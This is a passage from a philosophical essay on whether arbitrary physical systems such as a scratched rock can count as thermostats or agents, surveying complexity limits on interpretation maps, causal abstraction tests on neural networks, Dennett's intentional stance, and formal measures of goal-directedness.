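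The scratched rock is more troubling. *K*(*I*) is the length of the shortest program that gives the labels for the rock's patterns, and a program can compute those labels instead of listing them, which would take more than a million entries after twenty hours. The program starts with the room cold and the heater off, goes through the scratches in order, and applies the thermostat's rules to each one. Its length stays the same however long the rock sits there. The same method works for any machine and any device that records all the machine's inputs. The program's length is then roughly *K*(*M*), the length of the machine's own description, plus the length of some instructions for reading the record.

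A fixed limit on length would therefore admit such maps whenever the machine is simple. They are suspicious because each contains a complete copy of the machine. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse explains that his criterion discounts the simplicity of an interpretation by the complexity of the machine, so we should consider the map's length relative to *K*(*M*). He admits that he had been vague about what *K*(*M*) is. Still, the comparison suggests a useful benchmark. To treat a laptop as a word processor, we need rules for reading its memory and keyboard, which are much shorter than the word processor's code, but to treat a tape recorder as one, we need all of the code. The benchmark is less useful for a thermostat, because its two rules are about as short as any instructions for reading a switch or a scratch.

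Joslin raised the opposite worry, that ordinary computers need complicated maps because of features such as virtual memory, which keeps moving data around. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. This seems right for virtual memory, because the computer keeps a table of where everything is, and the map can use that table instead of listing the moves.

### Aaronson's waterfall

A short map can still perform an enormous amount of computation. About a page of code can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end, although it wouldn't finish choosing its first move in any realistic amount of time. A map could run this program without using any information from the physical system, then label the system's state with the program's output.

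Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, measures the work itself. Computational complexity theory studies the resources, such as time and memory, that it takes to solve a problem. He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess because some map pairs its states with good moves. Suppose somebody actually wanted to choose a move this way:

1. They encode the position on the board as a starting arrangement of the water.
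2. They let the water fall.
3. They translate the resulting arrangement into a move.

The first and third steps need a program to do the translating. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. If so, the translator does all the work of choosing moves and the waterfall contributes nothing. With a real chess computer, the translator only has to turn a picture on a screen into a move of a wooden piece, and it could not choose a move without the computer.

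The argument compares two programs, one with access to the waterfall and one without. Whether the first has an advantage is a mathematical question with the same answer for every observer. One could object that the waterfall may really have a chess-playing structure, and that the argument shows only how inconvenient it would be to use, but the comparison doesn't depend on how much trouble anyone is willing to take. Aaronson doesn't prove his conjecture, but it is hard to believe that a waterfall would help.

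The argument works best for hard problems. A thermostat only compares a temperature with 20 degrees, and anyone who can read its switch could make that comparison just as easily. By this test, a real thermostat is no more help than a rock in working out whether the heater should be on. The thermostat's real contribution is to turn the heater on, which warms the room without any translator.

### Finding any algorithm in a neural network

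Researchers who study neural networks face a practical version of the same problem. They want to know which algorithm a network uses, but they can directly observe only the numerical activations of its neurons. One approach is causal abstraction. Under this approach, a network runs an algorithm if interventions on its activations change its output in the same way as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm would. This test is much stricter than matching a trace because it covers what the network would have done had its activations been different.

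Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigate what happens to this test when the map is unrestricted. One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence starts with the first name or the second. It then outputs the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers proceed as follows:

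1. They choose an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, and designate some of those numbers as the algorithm's variable.
2. They run the network on one sentence, and then on another in which the names come in the other order.
3. They copy the designated numbers from the second run into the first, convert everything back into activations, and let the network finish.
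4. They check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give with its variable changed in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that succeed. A computer searches for the alignment map that maximizes it.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect one always exists under five assumptions:

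1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce any given output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption limits the theorem to a network and an algorithm that give the same answers. The theorem is therefore close to Chalmers's result that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour. The second assumption has much the same role as the input memory, because it makes each layer a complete record of the input. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some input could have produced.

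A map that exists might still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on new examples. They compared three kinds of map. An identity map assigns each variable to particular neurons. A linear map rotates the space of activations before making that assignment. A non-linear map is itself an invertible neural network, whose size they could vary.

In their simpler task, a small network receives four items and has to decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. In trained networks, linear maps were much worse at finding the intermediate comparisons in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the kind of map. Sutter and colleagues then tried untrained networks with random weights, and the most complex map still reached an accuracy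 of over 80 per cent.

The results for sentences were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned to name the right person. But non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

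A model with random weights doesn't compute who received the mango. The best explanation is that the map had learned to work it out, like the translator at the waterfall. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. What the maps could learn was also limited in practice. On the simpler task, no kind of map exceeded about 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that just copies the first item, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the size of the non-linear map.

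Intervention tests may still be useful despite these experiments, but a high score means little unless someone has limited the map's complexity. The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps, but there is evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Earlier researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Some of them penalized a probe's description length, but the field never agreed on a solution.

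The agent-like structure conjecture has the same problem. Someone who used an unrestricted map to search a network for a planner and a world-model might find both, even if the network's weights were random.

### Limiting the length of the policy

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* also uses a limit on length, but Altair applies it to the policy itself rather than to an interpretation of it. He wants to exclude lookup tables, which grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a table's behaviour follows some pattern, a shorter policy may produce the same behaviour by using the pattern. Altair writes that "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy". He hopes this structure will tend to be agent-like.

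How well this works depends on the length of the run. Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions, and the shortest good planner takes a million bits. A table for ten steps needs only 2,046 bits, one for each row, so any limit that allows the planner also allows the table. The table first exceeds a million bits at nineteen steps, and at thirty it needs more than two billion. This is why Altair considers what happens as the run gets longer.

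Altair also notes that if the limit is too low, no policy will perform well, since "there's only so much you can do in a ten-line python program". A limit of half a million bits would exclude the planner in the example, and the best remaining policy might be a crude rule such as a thermostat's. He therefore requires the limit to be at least the length of the description of a policy that is an agent, "whatever we mean by that". This keeps agents in the class, but we would have to know roughly what an agent is to set the limit. A better approach might be to try many limits and see whether the surviving policies have anything in common.

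### Languages made to order

Description length depends on the language, and someone can choose a language to get the result they want as easily as they can gerrymander a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes syntactic simplicity, which concerns the number and complexity of hypotheses, from ontological simplicity. Description length measures syntactic simplicity precisely, but only once the language is fixed.

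Nelson Goodman made the classic objection in the 1950s with the word "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Rejecting "grue" because its definition is longer and mentions a date assumes that we start with "green" and "blue". People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would be the complicated word to them. Likewise, "s1, s2, s5 or s6", the rock's "cold" states, would be a simple category to speakers who had a single word for it.

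The usual reply is the invariance theorem. If *A* and *B* are programming languages in which one can write every possible program, then for every object *x*, *K*ₐ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵦ(*x*) + *c*, where *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ are its complexities in *A* and *B*, and *c* is the length of a program in *A* that interprets *B*. To produce *x* in *A*, we can write the interpreter followed by the shortest program for *x* in *B*. The constant *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* relies on this to argue that a different reference machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant.

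Suppose *A* is an ordinary language, *B* is one designed for rocks, and *c* is a million bits. A map that takes a billion bits in *A* takes at least 999 million in *B*. So the theorem is a good defence against maps that keep growing. Words invented for today's states of the rock won't describe tomorrow's, so the dictionary has to grow along with the list of states.

The theorem places no useful limit on short maps, because *c* could easily be thousands of bits and the rock's labels for one day take only 16, two for each state. Even for a long map, somebody can design a language in which that map is a single word. The theorem then implies only that *c* must be about as long as the map was in the original language. We could also count the length of the dictionary, but we would have to write the dictionary in some language, and Goodman's two groups of speakers would disagree about which one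 to use.

A better reply is to fix the language before anyone chooses a rock and use it for every system, as with a list of disturbances. No language can make every map short, because it has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. A language chosen in advance is extremely unlikely to have a short description for the particular groups of states that one rock requires. Fixing the language prevents people from tailoring it to the result, but doesn't tell us which language to choose.

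We can also look at what it would take to build a detector. A strip made of two metals bends when it gets cold, whatever word we use for cold. A device that lights up in exactly s1, s2, s5 and s6 must recognise four unrelated arrangements of a rock. A machine that sorts emeralds by whether they are grue needs a calendar as well as a light sensor, even though "grue" is a short word. This argument seems convincing, but it relies on facts about physical mechanisms, and the length of the words no longer matters much. Schiller's proposal doesn't measure length either. He would let two physical states share a label only if swapping them would leave the organisation of the system's later behaviour unchanged. In the bucket, swapping two states would change the ripples that followed, and somebody would have to rebuild the translator.

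It is also unclear why a shorter description should be better. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of form, and that its connection with successful generalisation depends on interpretation. If he is right, being short counts in a map's favour only in languages where short descriptions tend to keep working in new cases.

### Where to put the cut-off

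Even in a fixed language, any exact limit looks arbitrary. It would be strange if a map of 10,000 bits were simple enough for a rock to count as a thermostat but one of 10,001 bits were not. Millhouse avoids this by making implementation a matter of degree. He considers thresholds but doesn't endorse one. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) also argues that implementation comes in degrees, but it measures shared features instead of the length of a map. It doesn't specify how much resemblance is necessary. It points out that computer scientists already describe some physical systems as better implementations of a design than others.

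The lack of an exact limit isn't a serious problem when the differences are large. "High voltage means 1" stays the same length for as long as a chip runs, while the lists for the bucket double in length with every coin. The benchmark of *K*(*M*) isn't arbitrary either, since a map that long has room for a complete copy of the machine. The conjecture also doesn't need a cut-off, because Altair's formula would return a *degree* of agent structure, to which the simplicity of the best interpretation could contribute.

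Borderline cases remain, and a thermostat is one of them because everything about it can be described so briefly. But we can still compare the complexity of two interpretations of the same object. Interpreting the scratched rock as a record of draughts requires only the rule that a long scratch means a draught. Interpreting it as a thermostat requires that rule and the thermostat's rules as well. So the rock is more genuinely a record of draughts than it is a thermostat, wherever we put the cut-off for complexity.

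## Comparing a goal-based description with a mechanical one

Comparing two interpretations of the same rock makes a cut-off unnecessary, and several people have proposed a similar comparison for agency. They ask whether describing a system by its goals predicts its behavior better than describing its mechanism, not just whether some goal fits it. They therefore reject premise 1, that anything is an agent if it fits the definition under at least one carving. A goal may fit a rock's behavior perfectly, but that is little evidence of agency if "it lies there" fits just as well and is shorter.

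### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance goes like this:

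1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really has beliefs. He finds that it works on people, chess computers and clams, and a little on lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning looks for the best way to the ground, and that you can protect a water pump by offering the lightning a better path.

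This seems to let in everything, but Dennett disqualifies a lectern because treating it as a rational agent gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. Suppose the lectern in a lecture hall believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

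It is tempting to object that this makes agency depend on how clever the observer is.

 

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, so they no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. He argues that they would still miss something real. If a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would miss that all of them are ways of ordering 500 shares. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

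This is a good answer about stockbrokers, but its reason for excluding the lectern still depends on what we happen to know. Someone who had never seen furniture would learn something useful from hearing that the lectern wants to stay where it is. A better reason for excluding it is that "it stays where it is" would teach them the same thing in fewer words.

### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes this idea of economy more precise. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form bars, and then adds random errors. A bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

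Suppose nine dots are wrong. Identifying each one takes about ten bits, so the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions might take 150 bits in all. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of the 225 exceptions takes more than 2,000 bits, which is worse than the bit map. The most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits, so a faint pattern remains. If half of the dots are wrong, the rule no longer shortens the description.

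Dennett also considers giving a picture a short name, such as "F", and transmitting only the name. A general system would need a name for every possible picture, and the longest names would take as many bits as the bit map. Describing the rock as a thermostat fails for a similar reason. Calling the first of its eight physical states "cold, off" doesn't help us transmit them, because we still have to tell the receiver which physical state that is.

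When a system is complicated enough, describing it by its goals can greatly reduce the work needed to predict it. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life from about ten trillion cells. We could predict its next move by applying the game's rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand generations, or we could look for a good chess move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but a person can do it in their head.

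*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this picture of high-level models as compressed data, and concludes that the usual justification for real patterns needs revision. Goal-based and mechanical descriptions can still be compared, because the comparison can use their predictions directly and need not treat a model as a compressed copy of its target.

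Checking only that a goal-based description is consistent with a system's dynamics can exclude very little, so it may not remove the need to compare that description with a mechanical one. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes only to check whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study a related framework. They interpret a system by imagining an environment with a success signal, and they allow the interpretation if the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success. They show that every system has such an interpretation. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal.

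Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one doesn't help much. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which include a dead thermostat. A system that chooses at random between two actions fails the requirement because it can be optimal only if both are equally good, and then always taking one of them would be optimal too.

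### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its outputs serve. Every physical system can be described in both ways, so they ask which description makes the observed outputs more probable:

1. List the possible devices and give each a prior weight *w*, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of their predictions is the device mixture, *M*ᴅ = Σ *w* × (probability of the observed outputs under that device, given the inputs).
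2. List the possible goals, work out how an agent with each goal would act, and average those predictions in the same way. This gives the agent mixture, *M*ᴀ.
3. Give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of one half.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. The halves cancel, and the probability that the system is an agent is *M*ᴀ / (*M*ᴀ + *M*ᴅ).

Averaging over goals protects against fitting a goal to the data afterwards. If a thousand goals have equal weight, the one that fits best starts with a weight of only a thousandth.

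Orseau and colleagues test this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls. The four possible goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon in the grid. To allow for mistakes, each agent takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*, and the mixture averages over all values of *ε* from 0 to 1. If the triangle makes twenty moves, each the only best move for reaching the magenta balloon, the model with that goal gives the run a probability of 1/21. Choosing moves at random would give it a probability of about one in a trillion.

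A device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the next cell (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes unreliable devices. Its predictions adjust quickly to repetition. If the triangle makes the same move all six times it is in a situation, the mixture gives those six moves a probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for random guessing.

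The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each run, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Lower is better, and a score one point lower means the run is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
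| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight run, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the run is *e*⁶·⁸⁵, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore 944 to 1, which is a probability of 944/945, or 0.999.

The roundabout route took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of an agent than the straight run, with a difference of 11.49. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the wasted moves. This seems right, since people who get lost on the way to a remote village are still obviously trying to get there.

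Random guessing among four directions would have scored 34.7 over the 25 steps of circling, so the four goals predict the circles worse than guessing does. For the 100 random moves, guessing would have scored 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Bayes' rule still gives the device a probability of 0.92 because the method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so a description can get a high probability even if it predicts poorly.

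### Which goals are on the list

The triangle that follows walls might seem to want to avoid them, but Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once we notice the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls was also not one of the four goals, so the agent mixture could not use it.

Another run shows how much the list matters. The triangle heads for one balloon but turns and goes to another before reaching it. The device mixture scores 64.49. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps a single goal scores 92.14, so the triangle appears to be a device, with odds of about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent mixture now scores 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

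Adding the change of goals only to rescue this run would have been a kind of gerrymandering, but there was an independent reason to include it. Earlier research on how people interpret actions had found that people often switch goals midway. A change at step 20 also lowers the score by about 4.4 points, while a blind guess lowers it by only 1.4 points per step, so an agent that seemed to want something new at every step would score worse than guesswork. The huge odds are still only as trustworthy as the list of hypotheses, so anyone who reports the odds should also report the list.

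### The thermostat as a borderline case

To extend the method beyond balloons, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each description by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which would favor shorter descriptions. They illustrate this with informal examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

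In the heated room, both descriptions predict every position of the switch, so watching the thermostat for longer doesn't help us choose between them. If the goal takes two more bits to write down than the rule, the odds will stay at four to one in favour of the mechanical description however long we watch. To learn more, we would have to interfere, for example by changing what the switch does, as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents.

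Dennett considers the thermostat a barely interesting example of a system that can be described as having beliefs. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its "beliefs" about heat in particular. He imagines giving it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other tasks, so it becomes harder to interpret its beliefs as being about anything except the temperature of a room.

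The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, is at the other extreme. Orseau and colleagues note that this network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is mostly an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the network is clearly an agent by their standard, although it only reacts to the board. Their comparison doesn't build a planner into the definition, which makes it a reasonable candidate for the behaviour clause of the agent-like structure conjecture and also means that the conjecture could turn out to be false.

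Dennett and the philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed about a similar question. On Dennett's account, Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists more clearly as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks that many small details could together produce the same pattern without any such structure. For example, the shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, even though they aren't written down anywhere in the bird.

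AlphaGo is a problem for this comparison, however, if only length counts. "Search every line of play and choose a winning move" is a mechanical description of a perfect Go player, and it is also short. A program can contain a planner and a goal, so the shortest mechanical description of an agent is at most as long as its goal plus a planner. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest also counting the time that a mechanical description takes to run. But their method does not count the planning that an agent does, so with this change everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice.

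Doubling the length of a goal before comparing it with the mechanical description does rule out *U*, the goal that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. *U* contains a full copy of the mechanical description, so its doubled length is about twice that of the description. A goal like winning at Go is still much shorter than the mechanical description after doubling. But the factor of two is arbitrary, and whether the thermostat counts as an agent would depend on it.

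### Scoring boundaries as well as goals

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. Their method therefore restricts the choice of goals but not the choice of boundaries or labels. If we apply it to the hillside rock using the labels "room cold" and "room warm" for inputs and "heater on" and "heater off" for outputs, the record is identical to one a crude thermostat would produce, so the method must return the same borderline result for both.

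We could try to score boundaries in the same way as goals. We would then have to test every candidate on how well it predicts the same record, such as the complete state of the hillside over eight hours. If we tested each one only on its own outputs, a boundary around something that never changes would score best, because constant outputs are trivial to predict. We would also have to count the length of each candidate's description of its boundary and labels against it, using a language fixed beforehand.

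Under these rules, a goal-based description of the rock would be worse than a mechanical one, because it needs 16 bits for the labels and some more for the thermostat's rules, and we would still have to describe the rock's physical states. A boundary around the switch, the heater and a rock on the floor would also be worse than the same boundary without the rock, since adding the rock makes the description longer without predicting anything new.

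Specifying a boundary can take many bits, though, and those bits count against the agent description. The straight run to the balloon favoured the agent description by 6.85 points, or about ten bits. Picking one of a thousand equally likely boundaries would have cancelled that advantage if the mechanical description needed no boundary. A row of ten cells over eight moments has 2⁸⁰ possible patterns, so picking a boundary from them at equal weights would take 80 bits. To make up for that, we would need either much longer observations or a good reason to favour some boundaries from the start. We would also need a model of the surroundings for each boundary, since we can't work out what an agent should do without knowing what its actions lead to.

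### Separating the goal from the planner

The method also assumes that agents are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all of an agent's skill and biases. A planner *p* and a reward *R* are compatible with a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and returns that policy.

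The table lists five pairs compatible with the working thermostat. The target is 19.5 degrees because the room ends up alternating between 19 and 20.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | Higher the closer the room is to 19.5 degrees |
| Chooses the worst action | Higher the further the room is from 19.5 degrees |
| Ignores the reward and follows the thermostat's rule | Zero everywhere |
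| Chooses whatever pays most at once | 1 for following the thermostat's rule, 0 otherwise |
| Chooses whatever pays least at once | −1 for following the thermostat's rule, 0 otherwise |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, and they prove that favoring simpler pairs does not exclude them. A short program can compute the policy from the simplest compatible pair by applying that pair's planner to its reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The description of each degenerate pair is therefore longer than that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant, provided that the language can express these steps briefly.

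Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description's length, so describing a person as skilfully pursuing happiness is about as simple as describing them as incompetently pursuing misery. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the main result, because a planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

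Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to record exactly how irrational people are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is an informal conjecture that they don't prove, but it is plausible.

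The result refutes the idea that behaviour and simplicity are enough to reveal what something wants, but it doesn't refute the comparison between agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues fix the planner in advance, which excludes the one that ignores its reward, and the rewards they consider, which are based on four balloons, don't include one for following a rule. Dennett does something similar when he tells us to attribute the desires that a system ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, and they conclude that people must share some because they often agree about what others want. The result shows that these assumptions are essential, because without them the "goal-based" description with a zero reward only restates the mechanical one.

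The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy, so there is nothing left to predict. In practice we see only part of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. If we infer a goal from ten journeys, we may be able to use it to predict where the eleventh will end, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

Looking inside a system might settle cases that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a very strong poker hand, but whose opponent, Bob, is betting as if his is stronger. She calls. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether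 it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. The name is no better evidence of this than the label "heater on" was for the rock.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

A more recent measure replaces the mechanical description with chance. MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as follows:

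1. Choose which variables are decisions, and choose a utility function.
2. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents with that goal at every level of competence.
3. Find the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract the score that blind guessing would get.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, and scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. Giving each direction a 50 per cent chance scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG,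 because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, regardless of its direction.

MEG has some sensible properties. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change it, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. It also depends on how demanding the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy for that target scored lower because more policies would have succeeded. If the utility function is unknown, they take the highest score over a class of functions. In the grid world this score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked like a good policy for a narrower goal.

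If we take the highest score over a class of goals, we may again be able to describe any system as an agent, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals that leave out the actions, such as goals about the state of the world. This excludes *U* but not the dead thermostat, which never turns the heater on. That is the best possible policy for making the room cold, so if we score each decision by the temperature it leads to, the dead thermostat gets 0.69 a minute, exactly as much as a working one. MEG compares a goal only with guesswork, which is easy to beat when predicting a switch that never moves. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is better here because it compares the goal with a description of the system as a device, and "always off" is an excellent description of that kind.

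MEG also can't be computed from a record alone, because it requires running other policies in the same environment, which nobody can do with the rock's "heater".

Later work on language models mostly starts from a known task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can still be fully goal-directed if it builds the best tower it can. Unlike MEG, this measure separates trying from succeeding, but someone must first tell the model what to try. Inferring an unknown goal is harder. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything,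 acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

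## Natural properties, separate parts and Markov blankets

Before we can apply a measure of goal-directedness, we have to choose a system and specify its inputs and outputs. A rule about which systems we may choose would restrict premise 3, which lets any region be the agent, or premise 4, which lets any collection of physical states be one value of a variable. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several such rules, but most of them either still allow the rock to count as an agent or exclude something that obviously is one.

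### Natural properties

The problem is older than electronic computers. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning how its parts are related, but not what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the theorem behind his objection. Given any collection of things and any structure that their number allows, some system of relations among those things has that structure. So saying only that the world has a certain structure leaves nothing to discover by observation except how many things it contains.

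Logicians treat a relation between two things as a set of ordered pairs. Eight pebbles form 64 ordered pairs, so there are 2⁶⁴ such relations among them, or about 18 billion billion. If we match each pebble with a member of a family of eight, one of these relations holds between two pebbles exactly when the first matches a parent and the second matches that parent's child. The pebbles then have the structure of the family, and eight teacups would too. The rock on the hillside could be described as a thermostat in much the same way, because the description required only eight distinct states and someone to choose the labels.

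Newman considered the reply that only real relations count, not invented ones. He thought its defenders would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, which is much harder to justify. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that *some* relations give the world a certain structure, so we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations, so we know a great deal, even if we can't identify the objects they relate. This distinction helps separate trivial claims about agents from substantive ones. "Some labels give this rock the structure of a thermostat" is true of anything with enough states, while "the temperature and the switch in this room have the structure of a thermostat" could easily be false. But the distinction doesn't explain why temperature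 is a better variable than the rock's "heater".

David Lewis gave a general answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He accepted that every collection of things, however mixed, has a property that belongs to all its members and nothing else, but he held that only a small minority of properties are natural, and that things resemble each other by sharing these. Mass and electric charge are the usual examples. Naturalness comes in degrees, and on Lewis's view a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. He was responding to an argument by Putnam about how words get their meanings, but his answer also works against Newman's objection.

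The temperature of a room has a fairly short definition in terms of the motion of molecules, whereas "room cold", as defined for the rock, needs a complete description of four arrangements of atoms. If Lewis is right, this difference is in the properties themselves, and a language with a single word for the four arrangements (or for "grue") would not change it.

Chalmers doubts that there is any such distinction among physical states. He points out that it would have to be objective, because whether something has a mind can't depend on which states we happen to find natural. Physics gives Lewis some support, since charge is not a category we made up. The more serious difficulty is that the properties that matter for agents are hard to define in physical terms. One thermostat uses a bent metal strip, another a drop of mercury and a third a computer chip, so "switched on" has no short physical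 definition that covers all three. Neither does "hungry" if it has to cover dogs and octopuses. A strict demand for natural properties would therefore exclude hunger as well as the rock's heater.

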